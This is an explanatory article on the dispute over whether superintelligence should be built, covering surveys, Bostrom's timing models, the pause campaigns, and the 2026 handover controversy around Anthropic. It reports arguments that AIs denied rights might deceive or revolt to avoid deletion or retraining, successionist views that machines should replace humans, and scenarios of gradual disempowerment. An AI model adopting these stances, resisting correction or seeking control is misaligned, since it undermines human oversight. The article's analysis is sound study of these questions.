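# Disagreement over whether advanced AI should be built, and its effect on AI advocacy

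## What the disagreement is about and who takes part

Leading AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly every kind of mental work, usually called superintelligence. Researchers, company staff, campaigners and politicians disagree about whether it would be good for humanity. Much of the disagreement is about the danger that people might lose control of the machines, or that the machines might kill everyone. Some disagreement would remain even if engineers solved every safety problem, because people also differ on whether they want to share the world with something far more capable than themselves.

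The dispute reached a wide public in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Three and a half years later, two members of the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposed to ban superintelligence permanently. In between, people signed the same statements despite wanting very different futures, and fell out over what to do even when they feared the same outcome.

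### The terms

Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most of them. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) makes the same distinction, with AGI equalling human reasoning and superintelligence surpassing it. But Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* says neither term has a clear-cut definition, and the campaign documents use both loosely.

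Two people who both say they oppose superintelligence may be opposing different systems, because definitions of the term vary. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release for the same statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), refers to "most" tasks instead of essentially all. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes AI "vastly more capable than humans". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary of the 2026 bill, sets a much lower threshold. It counts any system whose capabilities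 "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which includes AGI and, on a generous reading of "broad range", perhaps some systems already in use. The protest group Stop AI uses "AGI" for smarter-than-human AI, which most others would call superintelligence.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) defines it as the degree to which a system does what we want, but adds that people dispute what "what we want" means. It could mean one user's instructions, a company's interests or some combination of everybody's preferences, and these conflict. An aligned superintelligence could serve its owner perfectly and harm everyone else, so alignment does not guarantee a good result.

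Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bristow and colleagues note that people worried about runaway AI mostly use the phrase to mean extinction, while scholars of AI's present harms also apply "existential" to threats against particular people or communities. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their collective future, with or without extinction. For example, people might live comfortably while machines made every important decision and no election or strike could change the course of events. The preamble to the 2025 statement lists disempowerment and extinction as separate worries, and some people who doubt that AI will cause extinction still fear disempowerment.

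### Three questions that people run together

An argument about whether superintelligence is "a good idea" usually mixes three questions:

1. Would a safe superintelligence be good?
2. Would the superintelligence likely to be built on the present path be good?
3. Should anyone build one now?

People disagree about whether superintelligence would make the world better even if engineers could make it safe and people kept acceptable control over it. Those who think it would, and so consider superintelligence desirable in principle, cite cured diseases and abundance. Those who disagree raise concerns about work, dignity and human purpose.

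On the present path, the companies and states now competing to build superintelligence would build it soon. Judging that path requires forecasting whether alignment will work in time, who will own the system, and how governments will behave once one of them has it.

Whether anyone should build a superintelligence now depends on all of this, and also on whether rivals would stop too, whether governments could enforce a ban, and how much a delay would harm the people the technology might have helped. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. People can hold that objection whatever they think of superintelligence.

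Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of modern AI, comes close to answering yes, no, no. In Hardin's release he says that coming advances "could unlock solutions to major global challenges", and he discusses what it would take "to safely advance toward superintelligence". This suggests that he would welcome a safe superintelligence, though he does not quite say so. He also says that researchers must first learn to design systems incapable of harming people, and that the public must have a much stronger say. The companies now racing one another have met neither condition. He signed a call to prohibit development until both scientists and the public are satisfied.

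Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, signed the same call. He describes creating superintelligent machines as "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and completely unnecessary, which sounds much more like no, no, no. His signature and Bengio's show that both men oppose building superintelligence now, but not whether either would want it later. A third combination, yes, no, yes, is also coherent, since someone may expect the race to go badly, believe that nobody can stop it, and so want the most careful competitor to finish first.

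People who oppose building advanced AI now also disagree about how long development should stop. A pause is a temporary halt to developing more capable AI, usually until developers or governments meet stated conditions. A prohibition is a legal ban on superintelligence, either permanent or lasting until such conditions hold. The 2023 letter called for a pause, and the 2025 statement called for a conditional prohibition. Stop AI wants a permanent prohibition. Sanders and Casar combine a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced AI.

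### Who takes part

The groups below overlap. A professor may advise a campaign, and many people whose main worry is catastrophe have jobs at the AI companies they worry about.

**Academic machine-learning researchers** study and build systems that learn from data. Some of the best-known, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, favour restrictions. All three signed a one-sentence warning about extinction in May 2023, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists many other eminent signatories. Such a list is poor evidence of what the whole field thinks, and finding that out requires surveying its researchers.

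**Company staff** disagree with one another, and so do their employers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the 2023 warning while their companies went on building more capable systems; Meta's leaders did not sign. Some employees go further than their chief executives. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, also backed it, speaking only for himself. Scholz thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path, whereas Cerón Uribe's reason is compatible with thinking that success would be wonderful.

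**The AI safety community** consists of researchers, funders and advocates whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Its members have traditionally worked from the inside, with AI companies, research centres and think tanks, and have been wary of street campaigning because they want to be taken seriously, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The community's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* in Transformer, a publication that Coefficient Giving also funds.

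**AI ethics scholars** study present harms such as bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Some of them attacked the 2023 letter for focusing on speculative risks and neglecting the harm the industry was already causing. Bristow and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to different forecasts. People in AI safety generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that no one can control, while ethics scholars see a negligible chance of this in the foreseeable future. The two groups also tend to have different moral priorities. Safety researchers consider the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics scholars give priority to those who bear the heaviest burdens today.

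Even so, Bristow and colleagues find much common ground, including support for many of the same regulations and distrust of how seriously companies take responsibility. They warn against sorting everyone into two camps. Open-source developers and "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster, fit neither. Their essay draws on published arguments and doesn't count how many people hold each view.

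**Protest and lobbying groups** are small, recent and easy to confuse:

- *PauseAI* began in Utrecht in May 2023. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, names the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma as its founder and the Future of Life Institute as its largest single funder. It wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems, and it hopes to build "a global constituency" with the political will to get one, as its supporters write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. It rejects the label "anti-AI" and describes most of its members as techno-optimists.
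- *PauseAI US* is a separate organisation under Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist. It lobbies for a treaty to pause the most advanced development until there is representative oversight and developers can proceed safely, according to her profile, the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*. PauseAI has broken with it publicly, in a post titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, on the ground that attacks on people's character conflict with its commitment to nonviolence.
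- *Stop AI* dates from 2024. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had been involved in PauseAI and wanted to break the law in acts of civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Its protesters have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. The group says that it removed both founders in 2025 and that it remains nonviolent.
- *ControlAI*, set up in 2023, grew out of the AI startup Conjecture. It organises no demonstrations. It runs advertising campaigns and lobbies lawmakers, and Transformer counts as its main success a statement on extinction risk that it persuaded British MPs and Lords to sign.

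**The public** takes part in the debate mostly through opinion polls, and campaigners readily claim public support. In Idealist's *PauseAI US*, the group describes its members as belonging to "the 70% of Americans who want to Pause AI".

Four events recur throughout the dispute:

- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.
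- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety releases a one-sentence statement ranking extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- **22 October 2025:** The Future of Life Institute launches its Statement on Superintelligence, calling for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.
- **23 September 2026:** Sanders and Casar unveil the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

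### How to read the surveys

Survey results depend on whom the surveyors asked. "AI researchers" might mean authors at a few academic conferences, employees of the largest companies or people on a safety organisation's mailing list. "The public" often means adults in one country, frequently the United States. People who work on AI safety often chose the job because they already feared catastrophe, so a high level of worry among them partly reflects who enters the field.

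Next comes the response rate, the share of those invited who answered. Low rates matter because of selection bias: those who answer may differ from the group that the survey is meant to describe. Suppose that 15 percent of invited researchers reply and 60 percent of the replies favour a pause. Those supporters make up 9 percent of everyone invited. If every silent researcher opposed a pause, true support would be 9 percent; if every one favoured it, 94 percent. Reality is unlikely to lie at either end, but the replies alone cannot show where it does lie. The size of the error is

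bias = (1 − response rate) × (support among those who answered − support among those who did not).

If support among the 85 percent of researchers who did not reply were 50 percent, 10 points lower than among those who did, the survey would overstate the true figure by 0.85 × 10, or 8.5 percentage points. If both groups held the same views, this error would be zero however few people replied. A low response rate is therefore a reason to ask who did not reply, and more replies from the same sort of people would not reduce the error. Pollsters can weight their results to match a population's age, sex and education, but correcting for interest in AI, which makes some people more willing to answer, is harder.

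The Future of Life Institute reports that more than 134,000 people have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, an open petition. Only supporters sign, so the total does not measure what share of any population agrees.

The way a question is framed, meaning its wording and what it stresses, can also change the response. The same person may answer "Should governments ban superintelligence?" and "Should companies wait until superintelligence is safe?" differently, and may also answer differently depending on how superintelligence is defined. Results can also change when people restate them. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll found that 5 percent of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development. In Hardin's release, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, restated this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because someone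 who rejects unregulated development may want regulated development and may still want their own country to win.

Many surveys of experts ask only what respondents expect to happen, not what they want to happen. PauseAI US tells readers of Idealist that surveys of AI researchers "estimate a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction". Even if that figure is accurate, it does not show what the researchers want done. One who accepts it may think a five-in-six chance of a splendid future justifies the risk, while another may find the same risk unacceptable. An average may also differ from the typical answer. If nine researchers put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and one puts it at 95 percent, the mean is 14 percent, but the median, or middle answer, is 5 percent.

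## The view that superintelligence should be built

Many people who want superintelligence accept that it might kill everyone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, signed the 2023 extinction warning. He and those who share his hopes think mainly of the people who would die if the technology came too late to save them. Some writers argue instead that humans could prosper alongside AIs that never shared their goals. A smaller number think that machines should inherit the world, or at least run it.

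### Cures and wealth

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei writes that most people underestimate "how radical the upside of AI could be", and also underestimate the risks. He pictures millions of copies of systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He argues that they could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He expects medicine in that time to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He also hopes for economic growth of 20 percent a year in poor countries, but is less confident of that because corruption and weak institutions could get in the way.

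Amodei's reasons are partly personal. He traces his sense of urgency to his father's death in 2006. According to Fortune (2025), the cure rate for his father's illness rose from 50 percent to roughly 95 percent within three or four years.

Sam Altman of OpenAI writes more about abundance. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he expects intelligence and energy to become plentiful and cheap, lifting the usual limits on human progress. He wants to solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. In an earlier essay, *The Intelligence Age* (2024), he argues that unless enough computing power is built, people will fight wars over AI and it will mostly serve the rich. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also argued for wide access, writing in the Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that superintelligence should not be "restricted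 to a few institutions", as Semafor reported.

A lack of experiments may slow medicine more than a lack of ideas, because cells grow at their own speed and a trial of an anti-ageing drug has to wait for people to age. Amodei accepts much of this objection, so he predicts a decade of upheaval rather than a year, but he expects very capable researchers to find ways around many of the delays.

Others dislike the future that superintelligence is meant to bring. The essayist Jack Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, objects to Amodei's picture of a future in which AI does everything essential and paternalistic machines look after everyone. Amodei answers, in the same essay, that most people are not the best in the world at anything and still find their lives meaningful, largely through other people.

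His geniuses don't have to be far better than humans at everything, so someone could want every cure on his list and still oppose superintelligence. To rule out that position, one has to show that stopping short of superintelligence, or reaching it late, would lead to a great many deaths.

### Bostrom on the cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread alarm about the technology, has tried to quantify the harm of going without it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) writes that about 170,000 people die every day, so waiting to build superintelligence is not safe. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. He prefers this analogy to one that critics of AI companies often use, in which the companies are playing Russian roulette with humanity. He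 counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeded, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 percent a year. A person who faced only that risk would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

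(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. The result does not depend entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent, and if it also made life twice as good, 67 percent.

In practice people can also wait, and use the time to make the system safer. Bostrom's second model therefore sets the lives lost during a delay against the fall in risk that the delay buys. It has three quantities: the annual death rate before launch (*m*₀, set at 1/40, or 2.5 percent), the death rate after a successful launch (*m*₁, 1/1,400) and the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk of catastrophe (*r*). Rearranged, his formula puts the best launch date at the moment when the remaining risk has fallen to

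(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, this comes to about 19 percent. At that point another year's wait would lower the risk of catastrophe by about two percentage points, but about 2 percent of people would die in the meantime who would otherwise have survived the launch. The best wait therefore depends on how dangerous the system is at the start and how fast safety work goes. These are some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

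| Yearly cut in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

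Waiting is pointless when safety work achieves nothing, and unnecessary for long when it achieves a lot quickly. The longest waits fall in between.

The wait generally gets longer when Bostrom gives less weight to years far in the future, or assumes that a person's thousandth year is worth less than their fiftieth. He also expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so waiting is most valuable after the system exists and before anyone deploys it widely. He has a slogan for this approach, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the initial risk is 50 percent, and safety work speeds up sharply when AGI arrives. The best pause is then 1.3 years, taken between the system's completion and its wide deployment.

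The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait for better odds. On this reasoning, a government that gave extra weight to the worst off would launch sooner.

The model makes delay look much more harmful than it is by assuming a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths annually. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the world's population, because most people alive are young and will die decades from now. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, using 0.8 percent in the same formula lowers the acceptable risk at launch from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. The wait for a system that starts at 20 percent risk grows from eight months to roughly a decade. The best plan for people now alive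 is still to launch eventually, as Bostrom argues, but that plan looks much closer to what many advocates of a pause want.

The larger objection is that a model that counts only living people gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves that analysis for later work. In 2003 he argued that, from an impersonal point of view, even very long delays can be worth it if they lower existential risk. One reply is that governments seldom give much weight to people not yet conceived, or even to foreigners alive today, so counting everyone now living is already generous by political standards. This is a fair description of politics but a weak moral defence. Anyone who cares about humanity's long future can accept all of Bostrom's arithmetic and still want to wait.

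The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient chooses surgery for himself, but launching a superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including people who had refused. Bostrom does not claim that his models settle policy, but he warns that attempts to pause could backfire. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push the work into secret programmes by exempting the military, or become a permanent ban. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, ending it could lead to a sudden and more dangerous jump in AI capabilities.

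### Trading with AIs that have their own goals

Most of Bostrom's models assume that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, though he thinks this is far from certain. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and co-founder of the startup Mechanize, bases a case for optimism on the same doubt. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he argues that AIs with their own goals need not be a disaster, because people with conflicting goals routinely live together by trading and obeying laws.

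An AI may want something its owner does not. If the law treats it as property, it cannot own or refuse anything or appeal to anyone, and its owner may delete or retrain it at will. Deception or revolt may then be its only way of getting what it wants. If it instead has the right to hold property, make contracts and choose its work, it can pursue its goals peacefully, and violence becomes the riskier choice because the AI now has something to lose. Humans also gain from the goods and inventions that AIs sell them. The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009): people should worry less about whether future machines share their values than about whether those machines obey the law, much as retired people depend on the young to respect their savings.

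The obvious difficulty is that humans might have little to sell. Economists point out that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything, but the gain can be tiny. If an AI cooks 200 meals an hour and costs a dollar an hour to run, it can charge five cents for ten meals. A person who cooks ten meals an hour is still free to sell them, but nobody will pay more than the AI charges, and five cents an hour is not enough to live on.

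Barnett's case therefore depends more on property than on wages. Humans begin with nearly all the land, companies and capital, and in a much richer world the income from these could support everyone, provided that people who own nothing get a share. His case also depends on the law continuing to protect people's property. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that it would. They argue that as AI takes over human labour and thought, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI rebels. Voting and consumer choice grow weaker, and institutions have less reason to serve human interests because they no longer need human participation.

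Defenders of the trade argument reply that the AIs would need a stable legal order among themselves, and that robbing one class of owners would make every other owner fear for their own property. That concern would protect humans only if the AIs could not separate human property rights from their own. Human societies have often made such separations, with courts that reliably enforced contracts among citizens but denied the same protection to slaves or colonised peoples.

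### Machines as successors

Some thinkers believe it would not be a tragedy if humans lost their place to machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the classic statement of this view in *Mind Children* (1988), where he was hopeful about a future in which the human race is "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In his view, machines that grew out of human culture would be humanity's descendants, and parents do not usually want to stay in charge of their children for ever.

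Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argues that such a succession is inevitable. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he made the argument in four steps: no single authority can decide for humanity how the world should be run, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. In an earlier talk, *AI Succession* (2023), he urged people to prepare for the change rather than resist it.

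The first step describes present politics, which a treaty could change. Even if all four steps hold, they show only that succession will happen, not that it would be good. Sutton answers that people can choose how to regard the machines, and might take pride in them as parents do in their children. But some children turn out badly, and his argument doesn't guarantee that the machines won't.

Daniel Faggella, who runs the market research company Emerj, thinks superintelligence should be built if it would be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. It would have to be conscious and able to keep expanding into new kinds of value. But there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, and most of the people it would replace have never heard of the plan. Partly for these reasons, Faggella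 opposes the present race to build superintelligence and wants international governance while researchers learn what a worthy successor would be. He wants superintelligence more wholeheartedly than most AI company executives do, but he is closer to their critics on whether to build it now.

Few people seem to hold the successor view, but some of them are prominent. In *Handing over humanity*, the biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who describes humans as "an intermediary step" towards silicon. She also quotes Elon Musk, who has said that humanity, as a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system), could count it a great success if superintelligence went on to reach other stars. Teslo writes that Musk first took an interest in AI to oppose the same idea when Google's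 co-founder Larry Page put it forward.

### Handing over decisions

Teslo distinguishes the wish to see humans replaced from a view that critics call handoverism, which she finds far more common in San Francisco. On this view, humans survive, probably in comfort, and choose to let AI direct their future. Her main example is the blogger Scott Alexander. In *Against Against Handover*, he writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction "for itself and for humanity". The reasoning resembles the argument for self-driving cars, which is that once a machine reliably makes better decisions than people do, insisting on human control leads to more deaths.

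Teslo objects that nobody has explained how people could establish that such an AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean under it, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. Alexander's condition that people first satisfy themselves that the AI is aligned partly answers the first question, if they can meet it. It does not answer the other two, because a small group could make that judgment for everyone.

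Many people who expect a handover do not want one. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other once superintelligence existed and that it was still better than everybody dying. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this mood the "silent consensus". In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, he urged his audience to reject it and said that people in the industry share it because the outcome seems inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In November, OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), as his personal opinion.

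### The dispute of November 2026

The argument reached the heads of the companies a week later, on 25 November, when Axios published Madison Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026). People familiar with internal discussions told Mills that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She did not say how many. She also cited a slide from several years earlier, disclosed in litigation, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

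Mills connected these views with Amodei's public remarks. In February he said that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if their adversaries deployed them first. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he imagined one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to humans according to a judgement "derived from human values". But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

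Rivals had already criticized the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future", and at a New York Times conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". At the end of the month, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

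Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and that AI must stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it carry out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Axios stood by its story. A follow-up in Axios, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), quoted Amodei's complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division,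 sided with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026).

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that his post did not address the earlier remarks that Axios had quoted. Outside observers disagree about how much to infer from them. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public, and doubts that the slide, which he dates to 2023, had full corporate approval. The quotations fit Mowshowitz's reading better, since they all concern particular kinds of decision and none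 is a proposal that AI should rule. They are little evidence of what Amodei's employees believe, for which Mills had only anonymous sources. The companies were also competing for customers and investors, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before.

None of the executives in the quarrel publicly defended letting AI govern. The remaining dispute is whether Amodei's distinction between performing tasks and governing can be maintained. If AI systems write the software, run the laboratories and advise the ministers, each completes a task, but together they may leave people with little to decide, a process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Amodei accepts part of this, saying that some deployments may need to slow down or stop and that humans should supervise AI systems that help to build their successors. Mowshowitz thinks that most company leaders know how unwelcome a handover to AI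 would be but have no better plan. He opposes a handover too, but thinks every alternative he can find is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence at all.

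## The view that it should be built only once it is safe

Many people who look forward to the benefits of superintelligence, including Bengio, want developers to wait until they know how to make it safe before building it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that had forecast dire results from the race to build it a year earlier, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its researchers think people can slow superintelligence down until the world is ready, but can't hold it off forever.

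People who hold this view disagree about what to do in the meantime. Some try to stop the race between companies and states to build advanced AI. Others join the race because they expect it to continue regardless and want careful people near the front.

### Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025 Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argued that the AI safety community had split into two camps over this question. Members of the camp he called "Race to superintelligence safely" think superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and conclude that their own company or country should build it first. The other camp, "Don't race to superintelligence", thinks racing leads to uncontrollable machines, tyranny or extinction.

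Both camps had signed the 2023 extinction warning, and Tegmark wanted the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence to make the difference between them visible. He invited the heads of the leading American AI companies to sign it, and none did. But he did not think that employees necessarily shared their company's position. Someone at a top company told him that only fear for their career kept them from signing.

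Tegmark also wrote that those who would race tend to favour voluntary commitments, while those who would not race want binding standards like the ones for medicines, which a company must show to be safe before selling them. Companies could still build powerful tools under such standards, but superintelligence would have to wait until it could meet them, which might never happen. The link between camp and policy has since weakened. Amodei's company is in the race, yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and speed limits on AI development.

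People who replied to Tegmark raised several objections. One was that "Don't race" covers both people who would never build superintelligence and people who would build it in thirty years. These groups can support the same ban today but would disagree as soon as researchers announced that they had solved alignment. One commenter thought the distinction important but objected to asking people which side they were on, fearing that naming two camps would harden them and leave less room for mixed views. A defender of Tegmark answered that this was more than an ordinary difference of opinion, because one camp was doing something likely to kill everyone.

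Another commenter's views were consistent but fitted neither of Tegmark's camps. This person wanted both ambitious global coordination and safety research that would help if the race continued, and did not think that a relatively responsible developer should stop alone.

### Plan 1 and Plan 2

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark by a self-described "alignment pessimist", instead sorts people by what they work on. Plan 1 is to win international agreement to stop the race, and to build aligned superintelligence later from a better position. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. Someone who expects the race to end in catastrophe tends to work on Plan 1. Someone who thinks a little safety effort will probably be enough, or that governments will never agree to a strong slowdown, tends to work on Plan 2. People working on either plan can still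 hope the other succeeds.

Some simple algebra shows how these beliefs affect the choice. Let *c* be the chance of international coordination, *g* the chance of a good outcome with it, and *h* the chance of a good outcome without it. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

*c* × *g* + (1 − *c*) × *h*.

Adding one percentage point to *c* adds (*g* − *h*) points to the total, while adding one point to *h* adds (1 − *c*). Suppose everyone puts the chance of coordination at 5 percent. A pessimist who sets *g* at 80 percent and *h* at 10 percent gains 0.7 points from each extra point of coordination and 0.95 from each extra point of safety in a race. The pessimist should work on Plan 1 if the same effort would add at least 1.4 points of coordination for every point of safety. An optimist who sets *g* at 90 percent and *h* at 80 percent would need 9.5 points of coordination for every point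 of safety.

The choice therefore depends partly on how much difference one more person or dollar would make. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that Plan 1 receives so much less money that even people who put more hope in Plan 2 may do more good by supporting Plan 1. The essay gives no figures for this, and a shortage of money does not show that more would help, because a treaty may be out of reach however much campaigners spend.

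The essay also describes a third type of person, who wants status and then decides that they must build superintelligence first because they would do it most safely. Sincere people working on Plan 2 share social circles with this type and become reluctant to support Plan 1 in public. Commenters disagreed about how common the third type is. One commenter who had talked to several people working on Plan 2 found most of them sincere. They had followed the pessimists' argument but did not accept every step. Some thought that developers could keep AI systems open to correction by capping their abilities. Some doubted that AI would improve so suddenly that a single training run could be fatal, and some feared that a long pause would become unstable.

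Another commenter saw a direct conflict between the plans, because anyone who has given up on stopping the race and trusts their own safety work more than their rivals' has a reason to go faster.

### Whether a careful developer should stay in the race

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued that the company should keep up with the most advanced technology because its safety work depends largely on access to it. Anthropic could lose that access if it ran short of computing power, botched a major training run or missed a breakthrough.

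Amodei also argues that a careful company can influence its competitors, which he calls the "Race to the Top". It publishes safety methods that they can adopt, and its reputation attracts staff whom they also want. He distinguishes this from building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice won them over, and writes that after a few such conversations those companies almost always take more interest in it. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first and humanity would lose the benefits. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely.

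He concedes his critics' point that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, though it also has more influence. Critics think the acceleration matters more. One commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* considers Amodei among the people most responsible for the race that Anthropic uses to justify itself, since he gave OpenAI its current approach and then left to start a competitor. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 post about the Anthropic model of that name, reports that Amodei gave Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic never made this a firm public promise. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says that Anthropic was winning the race by September 2026. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks this happens to everyone who takes advanced AI seriously,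 and that whatever their original goal, "organizations converge to bringing it about faster".

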